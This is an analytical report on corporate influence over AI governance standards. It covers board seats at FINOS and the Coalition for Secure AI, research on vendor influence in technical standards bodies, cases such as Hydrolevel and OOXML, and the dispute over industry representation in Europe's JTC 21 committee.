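The two FINOS rows can't be combined into a current board list, because FINOS announces arrivals more often than departures and Morgan Stanley appears twice. *FINOS appoints new leadership amid expansion of global industry members*, a 2025 news report, names the new board representatives from DTCC, which settles securities trades, and Symphony, which sells messaging software to financial firms. Columbro (2026) welcomed Fidelity, TD and the data company BrightQuery in *A Note from the Executive Director*. Slides that FINOS (2026) showed in May add people from Morgan Stanley and the London Metal Exchange's parent group. The board's leaders also come from finance. In August 2025 FINOS announced a chair from RBC and a vice chair from BlackRock.

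Even on a generous count, the providers are well short of control. Red Hat, which IBM owns, and Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, also had representatives at the December 2024 meeting. If both still have seats, and Microsoft, GitHub and Nvidia do too, the providers have five votes. On a full board of 22, an ordinary motion needs 12 votes to pass, so 11 can block it. A charter change needs two-thirds of the whole board, or 15 votes, so 8 can block it. The five providers would need six allies to block an ordinary motion and three to block a charter change. Financial firms would have at least 13 votes if the eight from 2024 have stayed, enough to pass ordinary motions alone.

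Attendance also affects influence. Half the voting representatives make a quorum, so 11 people can hold a valid meeting, and 6 of them can pass or block a motion. Five providers who always attended would need only one more vote at such a meeting.

The Coalition for Secure AI started with the opposite balance of votes. It had six votes, so a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both required four. The four providers could have approved a motion under either rule without PayPal, the only deployer. The coalition has since added sponsors, so this count applies to its founding board, not its present one. The difference between the two groups reflects who set them up. Banks founded FINOS's predecessor, whereas technology companies launched the coalition to work on securing the systems they build.

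Several of these classifications are debatable. Nvidia mainly sells chips, but it also publishes models and sells cloud services. If it counted as "other", the coalition's providers would have had three of the six votes, enough to block a motion but not to pass one. Microsoft owns GitHub, so if both have seats, Microsoft's group has reached the charter's limit of two.

Financial firms can also be suppliers or have ties to them. BlackRock sells its Aladdin investment software, which includes AI features, to other investors. LSEG, which helps steer Common Cloud Controls, buys cloud services from Microsoft under a ten-year agreement. Microsoft bought about 4% of LSEG as part of the same deal in 2022. LSEG is mainly a customer, but its interests are closer to Microsoft's than an ordinary bank's are.

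A consultancy that advises both banks and cloud companies belongs under "other", unless it earns most of its money by reselling one provider's services. Sorting people by employer also misses their earlier careers. According to his FINOS biography, Protect AI's representative in 2024 had led the AI solution architects at Amazon's cloud business. That background may have made him sympathetic to cloud providers, or given him unusually good knowledge of their weaknesses.

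### What the boards decide

Under the FINOS charter, the board approves the budget, sets policies and decides which standards projects to accept. It can also set up conformance programmes, which check whether a product meets a FINOS specification. The board does not write controls. Its meetings are private unless it decides otherwise.

These powers affect which texts get money and attention. In the May 2026 slides, FINOS wrote that its AI governance and risk projects would need a "stronger steer from this board" on how firms should adopt them. By August it was planning to certify AI systems and products for use in finance. If banks start demanding that certificate, a provider on the board and its bank customers will both have a vote on the programme that assesses the provider's products.

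FINOS has since given some of this steering work to the AI Fund's board of financial firms. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) describes the new board as a way to choose which uses of AI the industry should test first. A provider that wants FINOS to concentrate on the provider's products would have to persuade these customers.

The Technical Oversight Committee works more closely with the texts than the Governing Board does. It approves new open-source projects, sets technical and security conventions and advises on technical disputes. The board chooses six of the committee's twelve voting members, and the existing committee members elect the rest. In the summer 2026 election, the four successful candidates came from Morgan Stanley, RBC, Amazon and a smaller firm, Revanite. Amazon has thus gained a vote on technical matters, although FINOS has not announced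 an Amazon representative on the Governing Board. Amazon is also involved in ways that a count of board seats would not show. Its cloud business offered its New York office for a June 2026 hackathon on FINOS projects, including the AI Governance Framework and Common Cloud Controls.

Other consortia separate funding from technical decisions more strictly. The FinOps Foundation, which develops practices for managing cloud spending, is also part of the Linux Foundation. According to its *Governing Board* page, board members generally have no vote on the technical council, and council members have none on the board. The board also includes practitioners with no ties to vendors. FINOS has no equivalent seats, but its charter allows non-voting advisers. In July 2026 it appointed Michael Hsu, a former head of the US national bank regulator, as an adviser on regulation.

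The Coalition for Secure AI said at its launch that its governing board would manage the overall technical agenda, while a steering committee of experts from industry and universities would oversee the working groups. Its board therefore seems to have a more direct say over subject matter than FINOS's board does, so the providers' strong position among its founders matters more.

### Who wrote the FINOS framework

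The AI Governance Framework grew out of a FINOS interest group on AI readiness. Fortune (2024) reported in April that Citi, Morgan Stanley and the consultancies Scott Logic and ControlPlane were leading the group. Two providers took part from the beginning without leading it, Databricks as an executive sponsor and Microsoft as a new member.

FINOS showed a draft at its New York conference that autumn and refined it through workshops and dozens of pull requests. In May 2025 the framework became a separate project with its own maintainers. Eberhardt (2025), in *New Project Announcement*, named five of them:

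- Colin Eberhardt of Scott Logic, the lead maintainer
- Vicente Herrera Garcia of ControlPlane
- Alvin Shih of Morgan Stanley
- Chamindra de Silva of Citi
- Asad Ateeque of NatWest

None of the five people on the list worked for a cloud company or a model developer, and they had formal authority over the text when version 1.0 came out the following month. In *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, Eberhardt (2025) credited a sub-group of the interest group with writing the framework's nearly 34,000 words. FINOS (2025) credited member banks with the step-by-step guides to red teaming (simulated attacks), prompt-injection testing and continuous monitoring.

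The timing is also evidence against provider control. Microsoft joined the Governing Board less than three weeks before the release, after others had been revising the text for nine months, so its seat is very unlikely to have shaped that version. Its employees could still have contributed through the interest group. When Microsoft joined, FINOS said that Microsoft and GitHub would contribute to the framework, so any effect of the board seat should appear in later versions.

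The consultancies also have interests. A firm that helps banks adopt AI can earn fees from a framework that banks find hard to apply alone, and Eberhardt's release notice included an offer to "discuss and assist" with trying out the framework. This interest would encourage a long and detailed text, but not necessarily one that spares the providers. Consultancies may also work for providers or depend on them for technical partnerships, and a list of maintainers does not show such ties.

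Authorship became harder to trace as the project grew. Version 2.0 added six pairs of risks and mitigations for AI agents, which FINOS credited to members and contributors from finance and "AI infrastructure". The latter could include cloud companies, chip makers or small software vendors. According to the Linux Foundation's *AI Governance Framework* page, by November 2026 the project had 13 active maintainers who could merge changes, and contributors had come from 45 companies. The page does not name the companies or show how much of the text each one wrote.

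The project's commit history, a public log of every accepted edit and the account that made it, is a starting point for that breakdown. A researcher would have to match accounts to employers at the time of each edit, then read the edits, since a corrected comma and a new control each count as one change. The log would still not show some influence. For example, a bank employee may submit wording that a provider suggested in a workshop, and a maintainer may rewrite a provider's proposal before merging it.

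FINOS publishes the framework under open licences that let anyone copy it, change it and publish a rival version, which formal standards seldom allow. A large bank that dislikes the framework could add the duties it wants providers to accept. But providers save effort only when many customers use the same list, so a provider would have little reason to follow a rival version until several big customers supported it.

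## What research on technical standards bodies shows about vendor influence

For more than a century, people have worried about company employees writing standards. Yates and Murphy recount that voluntary standard-setting began in engineering societies at the end of the nineteenth century. Murphy's *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting* describes an early dispute about the engineers companies sent to the committees. Some critics expected these engineers to serve their employers. Others claimed that only engineers of the highest ethical and technical calibre would join, and that they would serve the greater good.

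Economists have since tested the question on telecommunications and internet standards, where committees keep long records of who proposed what and when. Most of these are compatibility standards, which let products from different companies work together, and vendors usually fought over whose technology to use. An AI control list raises a different problem because it divides work between vendors and their customers, but people draft, negotiate and vote on both in much the same way.

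### Whose technology the committee chooses

In one of the first statistical studies, Weiss and Sirbu (1990) surveyed participants in a small number of contested choices between rival technologies for computer and telecommunications interfaces. A technology was more likely to win if larger firms backed it and if its backers submitted more written contributions. The backers' belief that their technology was superior made no significant difference.

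Coalitions that included powerful buyers of compatible products also did better, while the market power of sellers had no significant effect. This is encouraging for a group like FINOS, whose member banks are large customers of the cloud companies. But the study's sample was small, and large firms may have backed technologies that were going to win anyway. A firm's opinion of its own technology is also a poor measure of quality, so the result does not show that committees ignored merit.

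Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari used a better measure of merit and far more data in their study of W-CDMA, a third-generation mobile phone standard, and the patents that companies claimed were essential to it. A patent is essential if no product can follow the standard without using the patented invention. Owners of such patents can charge royalties or trade licences with rivals, so they have a reason to get their own inventions into the standard.

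Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011), in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*, compared 752 US patents that their owners had claimed as essential to a standard developed by 3GPP, an international partnership, with 9,562 randomly chosen patents from the same technical fields and years. They measured a patent's importance by how often later patents cited it, and its owner's involvement by how many new pieces of work the owner had supported in 3GPP.

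A patent's importance, measured by citations, and its owner's involvement in standard-setting both affected whether the owner claimed the patent as essential, but involvement had the larger effect. In one version of the model, an increase of one standard deviation in citations raised the odds of such a claim by about 35%, while the same increase in involvement roughly doubled them. The result was similar when involvement was measured by voting weight in the European telecommunications standards body, ETSI, which gives more votes to members with higher telecommunications revenue.

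These figures are based on companies' claims about their own patents, which ETSI does not check. A company that sends many engineers to meetings may be better at spotting patents it can claim. It may also have better engineers, as Bekkers and colleagues acknowledge, so skill could explain some of the apparent effect of involvement. Bekkers and colleagues also describe how influence could work without open conflict. Committee members often know and like one another, and may accept a colleague's patented idea as long as they can add their own. The members then all gain, and the companies that later have to license these patents pay for it.

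Other evidence shows that committees do pick good technology. Patents in the W-CDMA group averaged more than twice as many citations as other patents of the same age, while the comparison patents had slightly fewer than average. Rysman and Simcoe (2008) found the same pattern across several standards bodies, and that citations rose after a company disclosed a patent to the body. Committees therefore seem to choose important inventions and then make them more important. Citation counts don't establish whether a committee chose the best available option, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that vendors fill standards with worthless technology.

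### Influence from outside the committee

A company can also prepare its case outside the standards body. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, followed firms in 3GPP over several years and recorded which outside consortia they belonged to. Important firms join more groups, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of connections with the effect of size. To separate the two, Leiponen used two events that changed firms' connections: a merger between consortia and the arrival of a group of Asian firms.

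Firms that took part in consortia later contributed more to new specifications in 3GPP's committees. The ties they formed there also helped them when they requested changes to specifications already under way. In the working-paper version, Leiponen (2006) added that firms at the centre of the committees could use these requests to gain further influence. In both versions, Leiponen warns policymakers to keep consortia open and their fees affordable for small firms. The results cover how active and successful firms were, but don't show whether the standards got better or worse.

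AI providers have the same opportunity. Microsoft and Nvidia, which have been active in both FINOS and the Coalition for Secure AI, could work out a position with other technology companies in the coalition before discussing it with banks at FINOS. A bank that belongs only to FINOS would first see the position after the providers had agreed on it.

Vendors can also choose which standards body to approach. Lerner and Tirole (2006) modelled this choice and concluded that a technology's owner will pick the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade customers. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2007) compared the rules of dozens of standards bodies and found that those more oriented towards technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them. Vendors had many bodies to choose from in 2009, when one public list for information and communications technology had 298 entries and another had more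 than 400.

More recent work treats this competition as normal. *Competing Standard-Setting Organizations* reports an experiment in which 141 standards professionals working on connected devices chose between bodies with different members, rules and costs. Its premise is that standards bodies must consider their members' preferences when designing their governance. Strict limits on vendors are therefore risky for a consortium that depends on membership fees, because vendors can take their specifications and money to another group.

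### Why commercial stakes slow agreement

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), published in revised form in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, studies bargaining inside the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on. Anyone can join an IETF working group and submit a draft. The group's chair decides when the members have reached "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants.

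Simcoe starts from a model of a committee in which each member has its own design and all must agree on one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose companies A and B could adopt A's design today, and A would gain $10 million and B $4 million. If they wait, either design might win, and each company expects to gain $6 million after allowing for the cost of the delay. Together they would gain $14 million by adopting A's design today and expect only $12 million by waiting, but B will refuse unless A makes up the $2 million B would lose by not waiting.

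If A can pay B $2 million, they will agree, and A will keep $8 million. But standards bodies discourage cash payments, so A has to offer something else, such as a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence. Such concessions often cost A more than they are worth to B. If B gets only $1 of value for every $4 that A gives up, A would have to give up $8 million to win B's support. That would leave A with $2 million, so it also prefers to wait, even though waiting makes the pair worse off.

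In the full model, designs improve while the members negotiate, so some delay is worthwhile. The committee takes too long only if the winner gains more than the other members and concessions are an inefficient way to compensate those members. Under those conditions, higher stakes for the winner should usually mean longer delays.

To test this, Simcoe tracked 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003. The internet became big business in those years, and the share of IETF participants from the private sector rose from about 50% to more than 80%. Simcoe measured commercial stakes in each group by the share of organisations on its mailing list with commercial internet addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

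Groups with more companies might have been slower because they had harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore used a second type of IETF document as a comparison, one that gives information or describes experiments without the IETF's endorsement. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same groups, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. If technical difficulty caused the delays, both types of document should have slowed down in commercial groups.

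The standards slowed down much more than the comparison documents, by an additional 7.8 days of development for each extra percentage point of private-sector participation. A 30-point rise added nearly eight months to a typical standard. Other versions of the comparison gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point. The effect was strongest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were launching new products, and weak or absent in some areas of the network's older core.

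Standards with an academic or nonprofit author took about five months longer than the comparison would predict. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to bargain with. A large vendor can support a rival's proposal in one committee in return for help in another, while a professor with a single proposal cannot. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a hospital or consumer group on an AI committee would also have less to bargain with, even with a full vote.

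The study establishes that companies cared enough about voluntary standards to spend months fighting over them, but it does not show that users were worse off. Simcoe did not measure how the delay affected users, and a longer fight may produce a better standard. In earlier drafts of the paper, standards that took longer received more citations, though they may just have been more important. The mailing-list measure also treats all companies the same, including those that only wanted to buy working equipment.

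### Why users take little part

The cost of taking part, which discourages small banks, is an old problem that Foray (1995) analysed for users of information technology standards. Membership does not solve it. Bekkers and colleagues report that only 58 of the more than 300 firms that were members of 3GPP in 2000 supported even one piece of new work. Supporters had to help carry the work through to a finished text, and most members, including vendors, left this to others.

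Money only partly explains vendors' influence. Jakobs, Procter and Williams studied standards for electronic mail in the 1990s and found that users often discovered what they needed only after installing a system and trying to use it, when committees had usually settled the main design. Vendors know early what their products can do and which requirements would be expensive to meet. AI deployers are in a similar position to the email users. A hospital that has never had a model change without warning is unlikely to ask for a control on silent updates while the standard's first draft is still easy to revise.

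Jakobs and colleagues also doubted that adding more users to committees would be enough. Most users who took part came from large organisations and knew their own employer's needs, which could be very different from a small firm's. A representative of a global bank, for example, cannot easily speak for a credit union with no AI specialists. These findings come largely from interviews and surveys about a few technologies, so they are better at explaining why few users take part than at measuring how this affects the finished standards.

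The AI Governance Framework is a partial exception, since bank employees helped lead it. But banks are regulated and have to document their controls anyway, so an employer in a less regulated industry would have less reason to lend staff to such a project.

### Three cases of misuse

Statistical studies can show a pattern across hundreds of decisions but rarely reveal what anyone intended. Court cases and public disputes provide that detail, but few committee decisions lead to either, so these cases cannot show how common misconduct is.

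#### A private letter about a boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler safety code that most US states had adopted into law. The code required boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel if the water ran too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In early 1971, Hydrolevel, a smaller rival whose device had a short time delay, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

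John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee in charge of that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. Together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would satisfy the code. McDonnell & Miller sent it in April 1971. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin as chairman, and he drafted the answer without consulting the full subcommittee.

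The reply, on ASME letterhead, said that the device had to cut off the fuel immediately and warned that the water could fall to a dangerous level during a delay. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

Hydrolevel found out in 1972 and complained. By then James chaired the subcommittee, and he helped word ASME's second letter, which repeated the safety warning. Hydrolevel sued all three organisations in 1975. McDonnell & Miller and the insurer settled, but ASME kept contesting the suit, arguing that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.

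In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable under antitrust law because customers had reasonably believed that the two men's answer came from ASME, and ASME had given the men the positions they misused. The majority also thought that the threat of damages would encourage standards bodies to supervise their volunteers. ASME changed its procedures to require more people to review each reply, and began publishing the replies.

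This case comes closer than most to proving conflict, influence and harm. James had a clear conflict of interest, the plan produced an official interpretation of the code without changing its wording, and a competitor lost sales. Similar opportunities will arise with AI frameworks, because someone has to answer questions such as whether a provider's own test report satisfies a control that calls for "independent" testing. A customer who looked only at who drafted the control would miss this kind of influence.

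#### A packed meeting on electrical wiring

Six years later the Supreme Court considered a case about a 1980 vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code should allow plastic tubing for wiring. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal failed by four votes. The steel companies had followed the association's rules, and its board let the result stand.

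American antitrust law generally lets companies lobby governments, even for rules that hurt a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a steel maker claimed the same protection for its efforts to influence a private association's code, because many governments adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the association was a private body whose members had economic interests in the outcome. A company can therefore follow a standards group's voting rules and still break the law.

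#### Microsoft's document format at ISO

The fight over Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format behind modern Microsoft Office documents, tested formal standards bodies on a much larger scale. A rival format, OpenDocument, had become an ISO standard in 2006, and some governments were starting to require open formats. Microsoft stood to lose sales if those governments accepted only OpenDocument.

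Microsoft took OOXML to Ecma International, an industry standards association, which approved it in December 2006. Ecma then submitted it to ISO and IEC through a fast-track procedure for finished specifications. National bodies had five months to review about 6,000 pages before they voted in September 2007.

Shortly before Sweden's committee voted in late August, more than 20 companies joined it. Most were Microsoft partners, and they helped produce a large majority in favour. A Microsoft employee had written to partners offering marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft said that the offer broke its policy and that it had withdrawn it. The Swedish Standards Institute's rules allowed companies to join at the last minute, and it cancelled the vote only because one company had voted more than once. It had no time to hold another vote, so Sweden abstained.

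Around the same time, about ten countries upgraded their membership of the international committee, which gave their votes more weight. Most of them supported OOXML, but it still failed both of ISO's tests in September. It passed both after countries had a chance to change their votes.

| Test | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating countries in favour | At least two-thirds | 53% | 75% |
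| Negative share of all national votes | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

Between the two results, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with roughly 1,000 separate comments. They ran out of time and settled most of the proposed changes in one batch without discussing them individually. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed the approval. The management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals, and the standard came out in November 2008.

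Sweden's standards institute cancelled the votes of Microsoft's partners, and OOXML failed that round anyway, so those votes did not decide the outcome. The format passed only after Ecma had agreed to many technical changes and both sides had lobbied national bodies. IBM, which supported OpenDocument, campaigned for countries to vote no. The evidence of an attempt to pack a committee is strong, but nobody has shown how many countries would have voted differently without such efforts. Approval also had some public benefit because it gave archives and competing software makers a detailed description of a format that millions of people already used.

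Recruiting members at the last minute could work again on AI standards, including those of Europe's AI standards committee, which also relies on national delegations. FINOS's board is less vulnerable because the recruits would have to win or buy seats.

### Research on influence over AI policy

Researchers have only recently begun to study corporate influence over AI rules, and they have concentrated on governments. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and nonprofits, mostly in the United States. They conducted the interviews in January and February 2024, before the EU had adopted its AI Act or any American state had passed a broad AI law.

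In 15 of 17 interviews, experts pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards certain problems and solutions. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings. Yet most did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on what a captured policy looks like.

Experts said in interviews that companies have more money and people for standards work than other groups, and one suggested that some companies might be delaying AI standards on purpose. A former congressional staff member said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know more about them. Another expert worried about rules that would shift requirements from model developers to deployers. These are informed opinions, but the researchers did not compare drafts or test whether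 any standard had changed. They also did not interview anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the companies' own explanations are missing.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that could enable capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and looked for them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. They counted 249 instances. The most common types involved shaping public debate or getting around existing laws. Claims that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles.

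The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They had collected 25 while discussing capture, and took the other 75 from Reuters through a systematic search. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but 3% of the second. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance they could not agree on.

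One of the 27 mechanisms Birhane and colleagues list is standard-setting by a consortium that leaves out other relevant groups. Such a consortium could still write a standard that serves the people it excluded. The list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but the 249 instances counted in news coverage do not measure the mechanisms' effect on standards or show that any rule was captured. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not address causes or regulatory outcomes.

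### How far the findings apply to AI frameworks

In the older studies, the firms that did more of the committee work got more of what they wanted, and this finding probably applies to AI frameworks with little adjustment. Leiponen's results on outside alliances also seem likely to hold, because providers meet in several AI consortia at once.

The findings about rivalry are less useful here. When two vendors compete to have their technology in a standard, each has the money and expertise to expose the other's weak arguments, as IBM did in the OOXML dispute. But a control that requires the customer to test every model update saves every provider money, so no provider has a reason to object. That leaves the customers to object, and many of them are absent or know less about the technology. Some rivalry remains, since a provider that already shares detailed test results might support a disclosure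 rule that would burden its competitors.

In Simcoe's model, a standards committee is slow when members who would lose from a proposal hold out for something better. People who are not on the committee cannot hold out, so a group made up mostly of providers could agree within weeks on a text that shifts work to customers. The speed might then look like a sign that the text was uncontroversial.

It is also harder to tell whether a control is good than whether two devices can communicate, which engineers can test by connecting them. If a framework assigns a test to the wrong party, the mistake may show up only after a model update causes losses at a bank, and even then people may disagree about the cause. The evidence that standards bodies choose good technology is therefore only mildly reassuring about whether they divide duties well. Payment card security rules, which card companies wrote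 and merchants had to follow, are a closer parallel than mobile telephony.

Customers in finance, however, are unusually powerful. Weiss and Sirbu's result on powerful buyers suggests that the largest banks could win arguments against cloud companies, and the leadership of the FINOS framework is consistent with this. Small banks would benefit too, except on points that large banks prefer to settle in private contracts.

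Researchers could test these ideas by adapting Simcoe's method. FINOS's public log of edits covers both descriptions of risks and controls that assign tasks. Providers have a weaker financial interest in how the text describes a risk than in who must deal with it, so edits to the descriptions could serve as a rough comparison group. If provider employees' edits to the controls moved work to customers more often than other people's edits did, and their edits to the descriptions showed no similar slant, that would be evidence that providers influenced the text. To find out whether customers were worse off, researchers would have to follow the banks that adopted those controls.

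## The dispute over Europe's AI standards committee

The committee that writes Europe's AI standards keeps its working documents private, so outsiders can't look for provider influence edit by edit, as they can in FINOS's public log. The committee's standards will also carry far more legal weight than FINOS's work. Campaigners and the European Commission have disagreed since 2025 about whether technology companies dominate the committee, and each side has figures to support its view.

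CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards bodies that the EU recognises, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send experts and cast the votes. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) also takes part in the committee's work. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen.

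The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards in May 2023 and revised its request in 2025, after the AI Act had passed. The standards cover subjects such as risk management, transparency, human oversight, cyber security and quality management. They apply to high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or screens job candidates. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the committee is also responsible for considering international standards for adoption in Europe, particularly those from SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC.

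### How a committee's text gains legal effect

The AI Act sets many of its requirements in general terms. The maker of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level, for example, but the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. A harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, supplies the detail. It normally goes through five steps:

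1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the European standards bodies.
2. Experts in a working group draft the standard, while Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment and then vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the approved text against the law and its own request.
5. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

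Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough, so most will probably use the standard. For most high-risk systems, the maker assesses its own product without an outside check before it goes on sale. A vague standard would therefore leave the company to interpret its own obligations.

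Governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over defective stone used under a building, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it, and that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofits sought free access to standards that mostly concerned toy safety, and the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Neither ruling settled whether the public may see the minutes of the drafting meetings or the names of those who attended.

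JTC 21 is running late. The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but by 12 February 2026, when it answered questions from the European Ombudsman, it had not cited any AI Act standard in the Official Journal. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of existing experts took over the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passes the vote held with the public comment round can skip the second, formal vote. The quality management standard was the first to go out for public comment, later in October 2025. These measures save months, but they also leave the drafting to fewer people and remove a late chance to object.

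The legal deadline has moved too. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, partly because the standards were not ready. The Council of the EU gave final approval to a package of simplified AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

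### Why providers care about rules for other companies

Most of the duties behind these standards fall on the maker of the high-risk system, which the Act calls the "provider". This could be a small software firm selling a credit-scoring tool built on someone else's model. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models, yet Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM all have people on JTC 21, Europe's AI standards committee.

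Model developers have a stake in the standard partly because they also sell finished systems, and partly because companies that build systems on their models will need their help. To document how accurate its tool is or what data went into it, a system maker has to ask the model developer. The Act leaves the details of this help to negotiation, so the wording of the standard affects the maker's bargaining power. If the standard requires a particular test result, a small firm can tell its supplier that it cannot sell the product without it. If the standard is vaguer, the firm has to persuade the supplier to hand over something the law does not clearly require.

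Large companies also save money if they can follow the same rules everywhere. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence on EU policy, that global companies want European standards as close as possible to international ones. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, added that companies offer their internal policies as starting text because a standard that resembles them is easy to comply with.

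These interests do not always favour weak standards, since a developer may also want its customers to agree on one precise list of questions, as at FINOS.

### Two counts of the same committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory published *Bias baked in*. CEN and CENELEC publish no membership list, and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one, so the group's researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles or whom others clearly described as involved. They added a few from sources such as conference biographies, for a total of 143 people.

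| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not broken down | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 of the 143 people identified, or 55%. But the Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people were members, the business share would range from 39% if none of the 57 missing experts worked for a company or consultancy to 68% if all of them did.

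Corporate Europe Observatory's list seems likely to overstate the business share of JTC 21, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little from doing so. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, and several insiders thought its list looked accurate.

The 55% also covers many companies that are not AI providers. More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European firms, including Philips, which makes medical equipment, and DEKRA, which tests and certifies products. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. Together, these five companies employed about a tenth of the people identified. Philips might well side with the hospitals that buy its equipment against a model developer that will not disclose its test results.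 But most European companies had only one representative, who could not follow five working groups as closely as a team of four could.

In written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up most of the participants, and defended this as normal for highly technical standards. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, however, the Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched on 14 March 2025, but did not give the number of replies or the size of each category. The results are on an online platform that outsiders cannot open.

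Both counts could be accurate, because they may classify the consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with the companies, on the grounds that nobody knows who pays them, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might tick "independent". If all 24 did so, the company share of the 143 would fall to 38%. The Commission's four categories would then make up more than half if at least 12 of the 29 people in the last row also belonged to them.

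A difference in response rates could have a similar effect. In a hypothetical committee of 200, 110 people work for companies or consultancies and 90 do not. If 40% of the business members and 70% of the others answer, the organisers get 44 replies from business and 63 from everyone else. Business would hold 55% of the seats but send only 41% of the replies. A gap of this kind is plausible because a trade union representative chaired the task group, and members from civil society had more reason to want the survey to succeed.

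Nobody outside the committee can find out which explanation is right, and the Commission may not be able to either. The platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. A researcher with a full list of members, employers and clients could probably resolve the dispute quickly.

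### Who votes and who writes

National delegations approve the drafts, so even an exact count of the experts would not show who controls the text. Corporate Europe Observatory had better data on the delegations, because a few national bodies publish the membership of the committees that decide their positions. Industry made up more than half of the French committee, and civil society made up 4%. The British committee had 89 members, over half from industry and two from civil society. The Dutch committee listed 52 members, 30 of them from industry. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Huawei had people on both the French and British committees.

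Multinationals can join the committee through each national subsidiary, as they can for ISO. One anonymous expert described a meeting at which people from seven countries made very similar points. The expert later realised they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from one company supporting each other's comments from different national delegations.

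Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Microsoft hosted a full committee meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The head of a delegation has to present the position its national committee agreed on, so these employees could not simply vote as Microsoft wished. But they could still do a lot to shape that position beforehand, since people who chair or lead tend to be the ones with time to read the drafts.

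Very few people write the standards. An officer active in one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five did the writing. If that is typical, who those few writers are matters much more than the overall membership that both counts measure.

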